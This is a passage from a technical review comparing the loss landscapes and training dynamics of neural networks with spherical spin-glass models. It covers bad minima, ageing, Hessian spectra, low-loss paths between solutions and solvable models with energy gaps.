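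A smaller example has a single hidden ReLU unit and five points (x, y): (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The output max(x − 3, 0) fits the first three points exactly and misses each of the others by 3, for a total squared error of 18. No small change to the weights reduces this error. The output max(−7x − 4, 0) has an error of 14, because it fits the point at x = −1, although it is zero at x = 4 and x = 5. To move from the first solution to the second, the unit would have to switch from being active on the right side of the data to being active on the left.

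They also measured how often training fails on a four-point dataset they call the flattened XOR problem. Gradient descent solved it in 16 per cent of runs with two hidden ReLU units and in 86 per cent with seven. A network with seven hidden units has 29 parameters for four examples, well above the guarantee of four weights per example, yet about one run in seven failed. Such failures are consistent with the jamming argument, since inactive units reduce the number of weights that affect the output. The trend with size is still in the same direction as in the larger experiments.

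Later work made the constructions much more general. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training* (2022) chooses weights and biases so that the data reach only the linear parts of the activation functions. The network then behaves like a linear model on those data, and the best linear fit is a local minimum of the full network's loss. The paper proves that, for generic labels and any depth and width, such minima have higher loss than the global minimum.

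Bad minima therefore exist in networks of every size, including those that routinely train to zero loss. The spin-glass analogy also predicts that a typical descent ends in one of them, which a proof of their existence does not establish.

### Ageing during training

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, tested whether networks age in the way that the spin glass does. They saved the weights after a waiting time t_w and measured how far they moved in a further time t:

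$$D(t_w,t_w+t)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(w_i(t_w+t)-w_i(t_w)\big)^2 .$$

If the system ages, the curves for longer waiting times rise later. For comparison, the equations of the spherical model with p = 3 were solved for a sudden drop in temperature from infinity to 0.5, below the point at which the model becomes a glass. The model's curves coincide at first, level off at a plateau and leave it later for longer waiting times.

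They trained four networks with SGD at a fixed learning rate, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One had a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, one had three fully connected layers, one was a small convolutional network, and the last was ResNet18, a residual network with about 20 million weights. (They give the first network 3 × 10⁸ weights, but 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units make about 3 × 10⁷.)

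In all four, the loss stayed roughly constant at first, then fell approximately in proportion to the logarithm of time, and finally came close to zero. The weights aged while the loss fell and stopped ageing once it was near zero. The curves for different waiting times then coincided when Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided each by the strength of the gradient noise. At this stage the weights were drifting at the bottom of the landscape, with no sign of a plateau. In the spin glass, ageing continues at all times that do not grow with N. The ResNet18 runs were too short to reach a clean final stage, so the evidence that ageing ends is strongest for the simpler networks.

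The single-layer network also aged, although earlier work had indicated that wide networks of this kind have no barriers. Ageing alone is therefore poor evidence for a rough landscape. It also occurs when directions of descent become scarce and flat, which is how Cugliandolo and Kurchan explained it in the spin glass.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues then cut the hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10 and trained on CIFAR-10 again. The loss levelled off above zero, and the displacement curves looked like those of a glass, coinciding at short times and separating later. The group conjectured that a phase transition separates networks that learn easily from small ones with a rough landscape, and researchers followed up on this idea in the jamming experiments.

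Hertz and Tyrcha (2024), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, repeated the test closer to the transition. Their networks read Bach chorales one chord at a time and predicted the next chord, using 4,597 examples from 80 chorales. Recurrent connections within each layer let the networks retain information about earlier chords. With two hidden layers, the transition occurred at a width of about 68 units. At width 30, the displacement depended almost entirely on the ratio t/t_w, as in the spin glass. At widths 68 and 90, this held only for shorter waiting times t_w and broke down when the loss was close to its lowest value.

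The time needed to reach a given small loss grew like 1/(w − w_c) as the width w approached a critical value w_c. Some spin glasses slow down this way near a transition, but the pure spherical model does so only with an added field or a similar term. The rate at which the loss approached its final value also varied with width, with exponents of 0.52, 0.83 and 1.16 for widths 30, 68 and 90, whereas the pure model has a fixed exponent of 2/3. The measured exponents come mostly from single runs because training took so long. Hertz and Tyrcha compare their networks to a broader class of models, including a particle moving in a random potential.

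Kerr Winter and Janssen made a stricter comparison by training networks first with SGD and then with Langevin dynamics, whose noise is constant. They used about 10,000 networks with 4,830 to 34,522 weights each. At low noise, they found ageing in networks that were too small to fit the data or that had a penalty on large weights, but never in overparameterised ones. This seems to conflict with Baity-Jesi and colleagues, who saw large networks age, but the results probably differ because Kerr Winter and Janssen began measuring after SGD had already brought the loss close to zero.

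| Network | Final training loss | Ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical model, p = 3 | Stays above the ground state | Continues |
| One hidden layer, 10,000 units, CIFAR-10 | Near zero | Ends as the loss nears zero |
| One hidden layer, 10 units, CIFAR-10 | Positive | Continues |
| Recurrent, width 90, chorales | Near zero | Ends as the loss nears its lowest value |
| Recurrent, width 30, chorales | 0.13 bits per note | Continues |
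| Six hidden layers, width 72, MNIST | Near zero | None after the first stage |
| Six hidden layers, width 30, MNIST | About 0.01 | Present at low noise |

Kerr Winter and Janssen found that even the small networks differed from a glass in that none showed a plateau caused by trapping, and the time needed to move a given distance did not diverge at any positive noise level. They suggest that the basins of a network's loss are long and irregular, with no typical size in which the weights could get caught.

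One measurement did agree with the theory of glasses. The share of weights still close to their starting values fell like t^(−0.48), and a simplified theory of glasses predicts an exponent of −0.5. The match is weak evidence for glassy behaviour, because weights that diffuse independently of one another also give −0.5. The chance of finding a diffusing particle near its starting point falls like 1/√t.

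### The spectrum of the Hessian

In the pure spherical model, the Hessian eigenvalues at the threshold form a semicircle whose lower edge touches zero, and only about 0.2 per cent of them lie in the lowest hundredth of the range. Huang and Deng summarise measurements on trained networks that instead found a broad mass of eigenvalues close to zero and a few large positive outliers. Dauphin and colleagues had already seen the peak at zero in 2014.

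The split of the Hessian into A and B explains the peak. B shrinks to zero with the errors, so only A can remain at a solution with nearly zero loss. For a squared error, A has at most one non-zero eigenvalue per output for each training example. A network with 20 million weights, 50,000 training images and ten outputs can therefore have at most 500,000 of them, so at least 97.5 per cent of A's eigenvalues must be zero. The outliers arise when many examples have similar gradients and their contributions to A add up in one direction, which doesn't happen when every coefficient is independent.

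Geiger and colleagues checked the split just below the transition, where the loss is small but positive. With random data, U was about 0.75M, so A was zero in about a quarter of directions. A gap separated these zero eigenvalues from the non-zero ones, and the small remaining B broadened the peak at zero. In the spin glass, by contrast, descent ends with almost all curvatures clearly positive.

These measurements also make the index harder to use as a check on solutions. ReLU networks ended training with negative eigenvalues in about 10 per cent of directions. In the pure spin glass, that proportion would put them far above the threshold, but in a ReLU network a kink in the loss surface may hold the weights in place. Networks with the smooth activation function tanh had almost no negative eigenvalues. One with 2,232 weights had 11 negative eigenvalues after ten million steps and 6 after a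 hundred million. The 1 per cent of negative eigenvalues that Choromanska and colleagues found in their ReLU networks therefore does not show whether training had reached a minimum.

Baskerville, Granziol and Keating defended random-matrix theory in *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* (2021). They looked at the distances between neighbouring eigenvalues instead of the overall shape. First one rescales the spectrum so that the average distance s is 1 everywhere, which removes the shape. For the Gaussian matrices in the spin-glass calculation, the distances then follow very nearly

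$$P(s)=\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

Neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, so only 0.8 per cent of the distances between them are below a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5 per cent for independently scattered points. Baskerville and colleagues found close agreement with this spacing law in several types of network and on several data sets.

The agreement supports modeling the Hessian with random matrices, but it provides little information about the energy landscape. The same law holds for large classes of random matrices whose spectra have quite different overall shapes. One example is XᵀX for random data X, which is the Hessian of ordinary linear regression up to a constant. Linear regression has a convex loss, with no bad minima and no gap, yet its Hessian's eigenvalues repel each other in the same way. The threshold of the spin glass comes from the overall shape of the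 spectrum and how it shifts with energy, and the rescaling removes this information. Baskerville and colleagues therefore proposed a new model of the loss that allows for the peak and the outliers.

### Paths between solutions

The loss usually rises steeply along a straight line between the weights of two separately trained networks. In 2018, two groups showed that curved paths can avoid this rise. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues used a method from chemistry for finding the lowest-energy path of a reaction. They placed a chain of points between two solutions and moved the points toward lower loss while keeping the chain together.

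Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used a path with as little as one bend. It runs in a straight line from the first solution w_1 to an adjustable point θ, and from there to the second solution w_2. They trained θ to minimise the average loss along the path,

$$\int_0^1 \mathcal L\big(\phi_\theta(s)\big)\,ds ,$$

where φ_θ(s) is the position a fraction s of the way along. Both groups found paths of low loss between solutions of deep image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

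In the spin glass, any path from the ground state to another minimum must climb by at least 0.2 per cent of the ground state's depth for p = 3 and 2 per cent for p = 10. Such a small rise would be easy to miss on a path of roughly constant loss. The spin glass also allows nearly level paths between points just above the threshold, because the level set there is still connected. Low-loss paths are evidence against the analogy mainly because they join solutions with close to zero loss, the lowest value possible, whereas the spin glass's minima at the corresponding energies are isolated.

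A theorem by Nguyen, which Huang and Deng describe, goes further for sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear units. In these networks, the set of weights with a loss below any given level is connected, so all global minima belong to one valley. This is compatible with the hand-built bad minima if they are flat. The theorem rules out a strict local minimum above the global one, because it would be cut off from the rest of the set at its own level. From a flat minimum, such as a region where all the ReLUs are inactive, the weights can move sideways without climbing until they reach a point where the loss can decrease, although gradient descent still gets stuck there.

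Part of the connectedness comes from a symmetry that the spherical model lacks. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so every solution belongs to a continuous family.

### Small networks under spin-glass tests, and large models

Some recent studies apply methods from spin-glass research directly to networks. In *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 1,024 ReLU units. They took random walks away from trained solutions and found that the loss stayed flat at first, then rose, and with large steps levelled off at a high value. The walks give a rough idea of how wide a minimum is in random directions, but they did not search for other minima or for the saddle points between them.

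They also swapped hidden units, together with their weights, to make a second copy of a network with exactly the same output. The loss along the straight line between the two copies rose more when they swapped more units, and less in wider networks. The straight line need not be the lowest path, and the curved paths found in 2018 show that the loss can rise much less.

Liao and colleagues trained up to 200 networks of each size on MNIST from different starting weights. They then measured the distance between each pair of solutions, after matching up the hidden units to reduce differences due only to the units' order. With up to 256 hidden units, the distribution of distances had a single bell-shaped peak. With 512 and 1,024 units it had several peaks, which suggests that the solutions form clusters. The researchers compare this to replica symmetry breaking, the theory that Giorgio Parisi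 developed for spin glasses whose low-energy states form clusters within clusters.

In the pure spherical model, by contrast, the deep minima are almost all at right angles to each other, so the distances between them should have one narrow peak (plus, for even p, a second one for opposite points). The clusters also appeared with the optimiser Adam but not with SGD, so they may come more from the training method than from the landscape. Some of the evidence for a hierarchy depends on the distance measure used. For 256 units, a map of the ordinary distances shows no groups, but a map of the distances computed by the clustering algorithm still shows clear blocks.

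Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, uses a different mapping, in which the spins are neurons and the trained weights are the couplings between them. Li lets 1,000 copies of this system settle at a given temperature and measures how much their states overlap. At low temperature, the copies overlap more for trained networks than for random ones, and the difference keeps growing after the training loss levels off. The method may be useful for inspecting a finished network, but it cannot test predictions about the loss as a function of the weights because it keeps the weights fixed.

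None of these studies measures the loss surface of a large language model. The largest networks that Baity-Jesi and colleagues tested have tens of millions of weights. Kerr Winter and Janssen point out that their networks differ considerably from transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and Hertz and Tyrcha leave the attention mechanism of transformers to future work. One of Li's experiments uses a transformer that generates text in the style of Shakespeare, but Li measures a block of three ordinary layers that comes after it.

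The results for overparameterised image networks may not carry over to language models, which typically see far more examples than they have weights. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or 20 per weight. Text also contains identical passages with different continuations, a case that the jamming argument excludes. Because of these passages, no model can predict every token with certainty, and the lowest possible loss is positive. Nobody knows its value, so researchers cannot tell from a language model's final training loss whether there is an energy gap.

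## Energy gaps in solvable networks that learn from data, 2018 to 2026

In some simplified models of learning, theorists can calculate or bound both the lowest possible loss and the loss at which training stops. These models include features that the 2014 derivation removed, such as a set of examples to fit or a signal to find. Several of them have a gap between these two losses, though often for reasons that do not exist in the pure spin glass.

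### A spin glass with a hidden signal

The spiked tensor model is a spin glass with a signal hidden in its coefficients. The signal is a random point σ* on the sphere. Each coefficient is a product of p components of σ* plus Gaussian noise, and the task is to recover σ* from the coefficients. Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Passed & Spurious*, added a noisy matrix made from pairs of components. For p = 3, the loss is, up to a constant,

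$$H(\sigma)=G(\sigma)-N\,Q(r),\qquad Q(r)=\frac{r^3}{3\Delta_3}+\frac{r^2}{2\Delta_2}.$$

Here r is the overlap of σ with the signal, and Δ_3 and Δ_2 are the noise variances of the tensor and the matrix. G is a mixed spin glass with cubic and quadratic terms, and its energies at two points with overlap R have covariance N·Q(R). The control parameter is 1/Δ_2, the signal-to-noise ratio of the matrix.

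A random starting point is almost at right angles to the signal, with r of order 1/√N. If there is only a tensor, the signal's contribution is proportional to r³ in the energy, r² in the slope and r in the curvature. All three vanish at r = 0, so the landscape there is that of a spin glass without a signal, including its bad minima. A stronger signal helps only if its strength grows with N. The matrix helps because it adds a downward curvature of 1/Δ_2 towards the signal even at r = 0.

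Sarao Mannelli and colleagues counted the minima with the Kac–Rice formula and found that, for Δ_3 = 1, the bad minima disappear when 1/Δ_2 exceeds 2.57. They also solved the dynamical mean-field equations for gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and estimated that it finds the signal once 1/Δ_2 exceeds about 1.97. Between these two values, gradient flow succeeds even though bad minima exist.

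Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, explained how. Descent first approaches the threshold, where the semicircle of curvatures touches zero. The signal's extra curvature pulls a single eigenvalue out of the semicircle if it is larger than half the semicircle's radius, which gives the condition

$$\frac1{\Delta_2}>\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta_3}+\frac1{\Delta_2}} .$$

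For Δ_3 = 1 this means 1/Δ_2 > 2, close to the numerical estimate. Above this value, the threshold minima become saddles with one downward direction, towards the signal. At 1/Δ_2 = 2.3, the curvature in this direction is only −0.022, while the other curvatures range from 0 to 8.3. Deeper minima have all their curvatures slightly above zero, so they need a somewhat stronger signal to become unstable. Descent from a random start does not reach these deeper minima, so they do not obstruct it.

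The table gives energies per spin for the four signal strengths in the paper, calculated with Δ_3 = 1.

| 1/Δ_2 | Threshold | Global minimum | Overlap of global minimum with signal | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.568 | −1.611 | 0.69 | Stays at the threshold |
| 1.9 | −1.693 | −1.802 | 0.77 | Stays at the threshold |
| 2.3 | −1.808 | −1.997 | 0.81 | Leaves it and finds the signal |
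| 2.7 | −1.917 | −2.194 | 0.84 | Leaves it and finds the signal |

At 1/Δ_2 = 1.9, descent stops 0.109 above the global minimum, or 6 per cent of its depth. Nearly all of this gap comes from failing to find the signal. Very little corresponds to E_0 − E_∞, because the lowest minimum unrelated to the signal has an energy of about −1.694, only 0.002 below the threshold. A slightly stronger signal removes the gap, even though it also increases the distance between the threshold and the global minimum.

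The number of bad minima that descent avoids grows exponentially with the number of spins, but the growth rate is small. At 1/Δ_2 = 2, the complexity formula gives a rate of about 0.001 per spin, compared with 0.013 in the pure cubic model. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than the exponential, that is about three bad minima for 1,000 spins and 20,000 for 10,000 spins.

Less noise in the tensor makes the problem harder for gradient flow. If Δ_3 falls from 1 to 0.1, the matrix's signal-to-noise ratio has to rise from 2 to 5, because the loss then gives more weight to the tensor, which provides no direction toward the signal at r = 0. Approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that corrects each estimate for the influence of the previous one, needs a ratio of only 1.62 when Δ_3 = 1. Between 1.62 and 2, the gap is therefore a limitation of gradient flow. The pure spin glass has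 no such range, because no Lipschitz algorithm gets below its threshold energy.

Physicists derived the condition for gradient flow, but it has not been rigorously proved. One of its two derivations assumes that the system gradually forgets its earlier configurations. Later work has questioned this assumption for mixed models, but the 2025 renormalization study supports it for random starts.

### Random labels and the capacity of a network

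Random labels contain no signal, so the only question is how many a network can fit. The simplest case is the perceptron, a single unit with N weights whose output is the sign of w·x/√N. For P examples, the control parameter is the number of examples per weight, α = P/N. The capacity is the largest α at which some setting of the weights fits every example, so the lowest possible error below capacity is zero.

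In an ordinary perceptron with continuous weights, each example rules out half the sphere. The region that remains is convex, which makes finding a solution easy. The negative perceptron has a looser requirement: an example with label y counts as satisfied if y(w·x)/√N exceeds a negative number κ. With κ = −0.5, each example rules out a cap covering 31 per cent of the sphere. The remaining region is usually not convex, since a straight path between two solutions can cross a cap.

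The set of solutions can have a simple shape. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, cite earlier work showing that the negative perceptron's solutions form a star-shaped set. Such a set has a central part from which the shortest path to any other solution stays inside the set. They found the same shape in a network with one hidden layer when there were few examples per weight.

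The network is a tree committee machine, in which each hidden unit receives a separate share of the N inputs. The output weights are fixed at 1 or −1, which leaves N weights to train. With 1,000 weights, 50 hidden ReLU units and random labels, gradient descent fitted all the examples up to about α = 1.8. The capacity, which other researchers had calculated for very large networks, is about 2.65. Between these values, solutions exist but gradient descent does not find them. The 1.8 depends somewhat on network size and training time, but the gap to 2.65 is large.

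Zambon and colleagues then explored the low-loss region at α = 1.8. Solutions from separate runs had an overlap of about 0.6, whereas the deep minima of the pure spin glass are almost at right angles to each other. A random search at low temperature stayed close to its starting solution, as it would in a glass. But when the researchers ran two searches together and prevented them from moving apart, they met without crossing a significant barrier or misclassifying any example. The loss was 0.068 at the meeting points and 0.085 at the original solutions. The researchers describe the region as spiky, with the solutions from gradient descent on spikes around a narrow centre.

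At α = 0.2, the low-temperature search no longer got stuck. The shortest path between two typical solutions still had errors on it, but a solution that classified every example with a wide enough margin had an error-free path to each of them. This result comes from a non-rigorous calculation for very wide networks.

Low-loss paths do not explain why descent fails above α = 1.8. The paths at that density connect solutions that descent had already found, so they provide no information about solutions closer to capacity.

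### An activation function that keeps the gap open

In the 2014 derivation and its extension by Baskerville and colleagues, the energy gap is the same for every activation function. For perceptrons, the activation function can determine whether descent has any chance of fitting the examples. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, studied a perceptron with weights of ±1 and the output

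$$\varphi_\delta(h)=-\operatorname{sgn}\!\Big(\sin\frac{\pi h}{\delta}\Big),\qquad h=\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt N}.$$

The output changes sign each time h moves by δ. When δ is small, a slight change in the weights can reverse many outputs.

In the limit of small δ, solutions to the random-label problem exist up to α = 1. The expected number of solutions gives the same threshold, since each of the 2^N weight settings fits P random labels with probability 2^(−P), so on average 2^(N−P) settings fit every label. Yet the solutions have an overlap gap at every α between 0 and 1.

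A similar count shows why. Consider m weight settings, each pair of which differs in 1 per cent of the weights, an overlap of 0.98. There are 2^N choices for the first setting and at most about 2^(0.081N) for each of the others. For very small δ, the outputs of the m settings are practically independent, so the chance that all of them fit the labels is 2^(−mP). The expected number of such groups is therefore at most about

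$$2^{N\left[1+0.081(m-1)-m\alpha\right]} .$$

With α = 0.2 and m = 8, the exponent is −0.03N, so a large network almost certainly has no such group. For smaller α, the same argument works with a higher overlap and more solutions. Any algorithm whose output changes only slightly when the examples change slightly therefore fails, by the same reasoning that limits Lipschitz algorithms.

The result concerns exact solutions, so it gives no figure for how many examples a stable algorithm must leave unfitted. Benedetti and colleagues also point out that an overlap gap does not always make a problem hard. Systems of random linear equations in binary variables can have disconnected solutions, but Gaussian elimination solves them quickly.

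At a fixed δ, the overlap gap begins at some positive α, so adding weights still helps, but this starting point moves towards zero as the oscillation gets faster. In a second version, a teacher perceptron with fixed weights supplies the labels, and the task is to recover those weights. Message passing needs more examples per weight to succeed as δ shrinks.

### Bad minima without any randomness

Researchers can also use teacher networks to study bad minima without a random landscape. The student has the same form as the teacher and at least as many hidden units, so its lowest possible loss is zero. In 2018, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that such a student can have bad minima when the units are ReLUs. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli worked out the structure of these minima.

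Their model adds the outputs of the hidden units. The teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and the inputs are Gaussian. The loss is the average squared error over all possible inputs, as if the training set were infinite, so the control parameter is the number of extra hidden units in the student, not the amount of data per weight. The loss depends only on the overlaps among the weight vectors, so it does not change with the input dimension.

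At a bad minimum, some student units point away from the teacher units they should match. A ReLU unit that points in exactly the opposite direction is active only where its teacher unit outputs zero, so that teacher unit contributes nothing directly to its gradient. The other student units adjust to compensate for the error, which keeps the reversed units in place. The possible final losses form separate levels, one for each number of reversed units.

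Huang and colleagues followed gradient flow from 10,000 random starts, with a teacher of 17 units. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with each number of reversed units. Runs that ended with zero reversed units reached the global minimum.

| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
| 1 | 27.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
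| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0.00 |

Adding one extra unit removes the minima with a single reversed unit, because the loss can then fall in a new direction. Minima with two or more reversed units can survive in a different form. With two extra units, almost every run in this experiment succeeds, although ordinary gradient descent succeeds in 77.5 per cent of runs in another comparison in the same paper.

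These results differ from the spin glass in two ways. First, neither the teacher nor the loss contains random coefficients, so disorder cannot cause the gap. Second, restarting helps, whereas in a large spin glass every run stops at nearly the same energy. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of reaching the global minimum, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of ten runs will reach it.

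The infinite training set limits the comparison with practical networks because it excludes the case where a network has more weights than it needs to fit a finite set of examples. In the jamming experiments, gaps disappeared in that case.

### Output weights that can grow

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, included a finite training set and found a regime in which the hidden units behave like a spin glass. Their network has K hidden units and the output

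$$f(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where φ is the activation function and each w_i is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. With n training examples, the control parameter is α = n/(Kd), roughly the number of examples per weight. To make the dynamics solvable, they replaced the prediction errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. They then studied the dynamical mean-field equations for large K.

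In the first case, the network was trained on labels that were pure noise, with every output weight a_i fixed at γ√K. For α below 1, gradient flow reached zero training error if γ was above a critical value γ*, and stopped at a positive error otherwise. Some of that error may be unavoidable, because by a theorem of Peter Bartlett, a network of this kind cannot fit noise unless its output weights are at least on the order of √K. A positive final error therefore does not prove that there is an energy gap, which would require a lower error to be possible at the same γ.

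The remaining error disappears if training can also change the output weights. They grow over a time proportional to K until γ is close to γ*, and the network then fits the noise. The hidden weights adapt much faster, so at each moment the error is about what it would be if the output weights were fixed at their current size. The 2014 derivation fixed the norm of all the weights, an assumption that Choromanska and colleagues considered plausible. In this model, fixing the size of the output weights alone is enough to leave an error.

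The spin glass appears if the output weights start out small. Writing out the squared error gives

$$\frac1{2n}\sum_{k}\big(y_k-f(x_k)\big)^2=\frac1{2n}\sum_k y_k^2-\frac1n\sum_k y_kf(x_k)+\frac1{2n}\sum_k f(x_k)^2 .$$

The first term does not depend on the weights. While the outputs are small, the second term, which is linear in the output, drives most of the movement of the hidden weights. If the labels are noise, this term is a random function of each w_i on a sphere. Montanari and Urbani found that over times of order √K, each hidden unit moves like a mixed spherical spin glass and depends on the others only through the common size of the output weights.

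The 2014 derivation made the whole loss linear, whereas here the linear term dominates for only part of training, during which the training error barely changes. Once the outputs have grown, the squared term also matters, and the network then fits its examples.

Montanari and Urbani also used labels that depend on one hidden direction in the input, plus noise. In an example with α = 0.3 and noise of standard deviation 0.3, a wide network that starts with small output weights first learns this direction. Its training and test errors both approach 0.045, which is half the noise variance and the lowest possible test error. Over times of order K or longer, the training error falls to zero while the test error rises, and the hidden units lose most of their alignment with the hidden direction.

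This supports the 2014 claim that the global minimum can overfit. But the landscape doesn't prevent this network from reaching the global minimum, so training has to stop early to avoid overfitting. With the same number of examples per weight, wider networks begin to overfit later.

The analysis of the equations is not rigorous, but simulations of two-layer networks trained with SGD agreed well with it. Montanari and Urbani proved, under mild conditions, that the test and training errors stay close for times much shorter than K^(1/4).

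### Which gaps resemble the one in the spin glass

The table compares the shortfalls in these models with E_0 − E_∞ in the pure spherical model.

| Model | Where training falls short | What removes the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Pure spherical model, p ≥ 3 | Always, by E_0 − E_∞ per spin | Nothing, if p is fixed |
| Spiked matrix-tensor, Δ_3 = 1 | 1/Δ_2 below 2 | A stronger signal in the matrix |
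| Tree committee machine, random labels | α between about 1.8 and 2.65 | More weights per example |
| Square wave perceptron, random labels, δ → 0 | Every α between 0 and 1, for stable algorithms | Slower oscillation together with more weights per example |
| ReLU student and teacher | Most runs without extra units | Extra hidden units, in almost all runs |
| Two-layer network, noise labels, α below 1 | γ fixed below γ* | Output weights that can grow |

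The spiked model is closest to the spin glass. Descent stops at the same kind of threshold, among minima whose lowest curvature is zero, although most of the energy gap arises because descent misses the signal. The square wave perceptron shares the spin glass's overlap gap. In the tree committee machine, random examples also create disorder, but the solutions that descent finds are connected, unlike the deep minima of the spin glass.

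The gap in the ReLU student occurs without disorder, so its cause is different from that of the gap in spin-glass models. The two-layer network trained on noise behaves like a spin glass for a time, but its final error depends on whether the output weights can grow.

More parameters help in both the tree committee machine and the ReLU student, but for different reasons. In the tree committee machine, extra weights reduce the number of constraints per weight. In the ReLU student, an extra unit makes it possible to escape some bad minima, even though the training set is infinite. The 2014 derivation excludes both effects because the relative size of its gap depends on neither the number of examples nor the width of the network.
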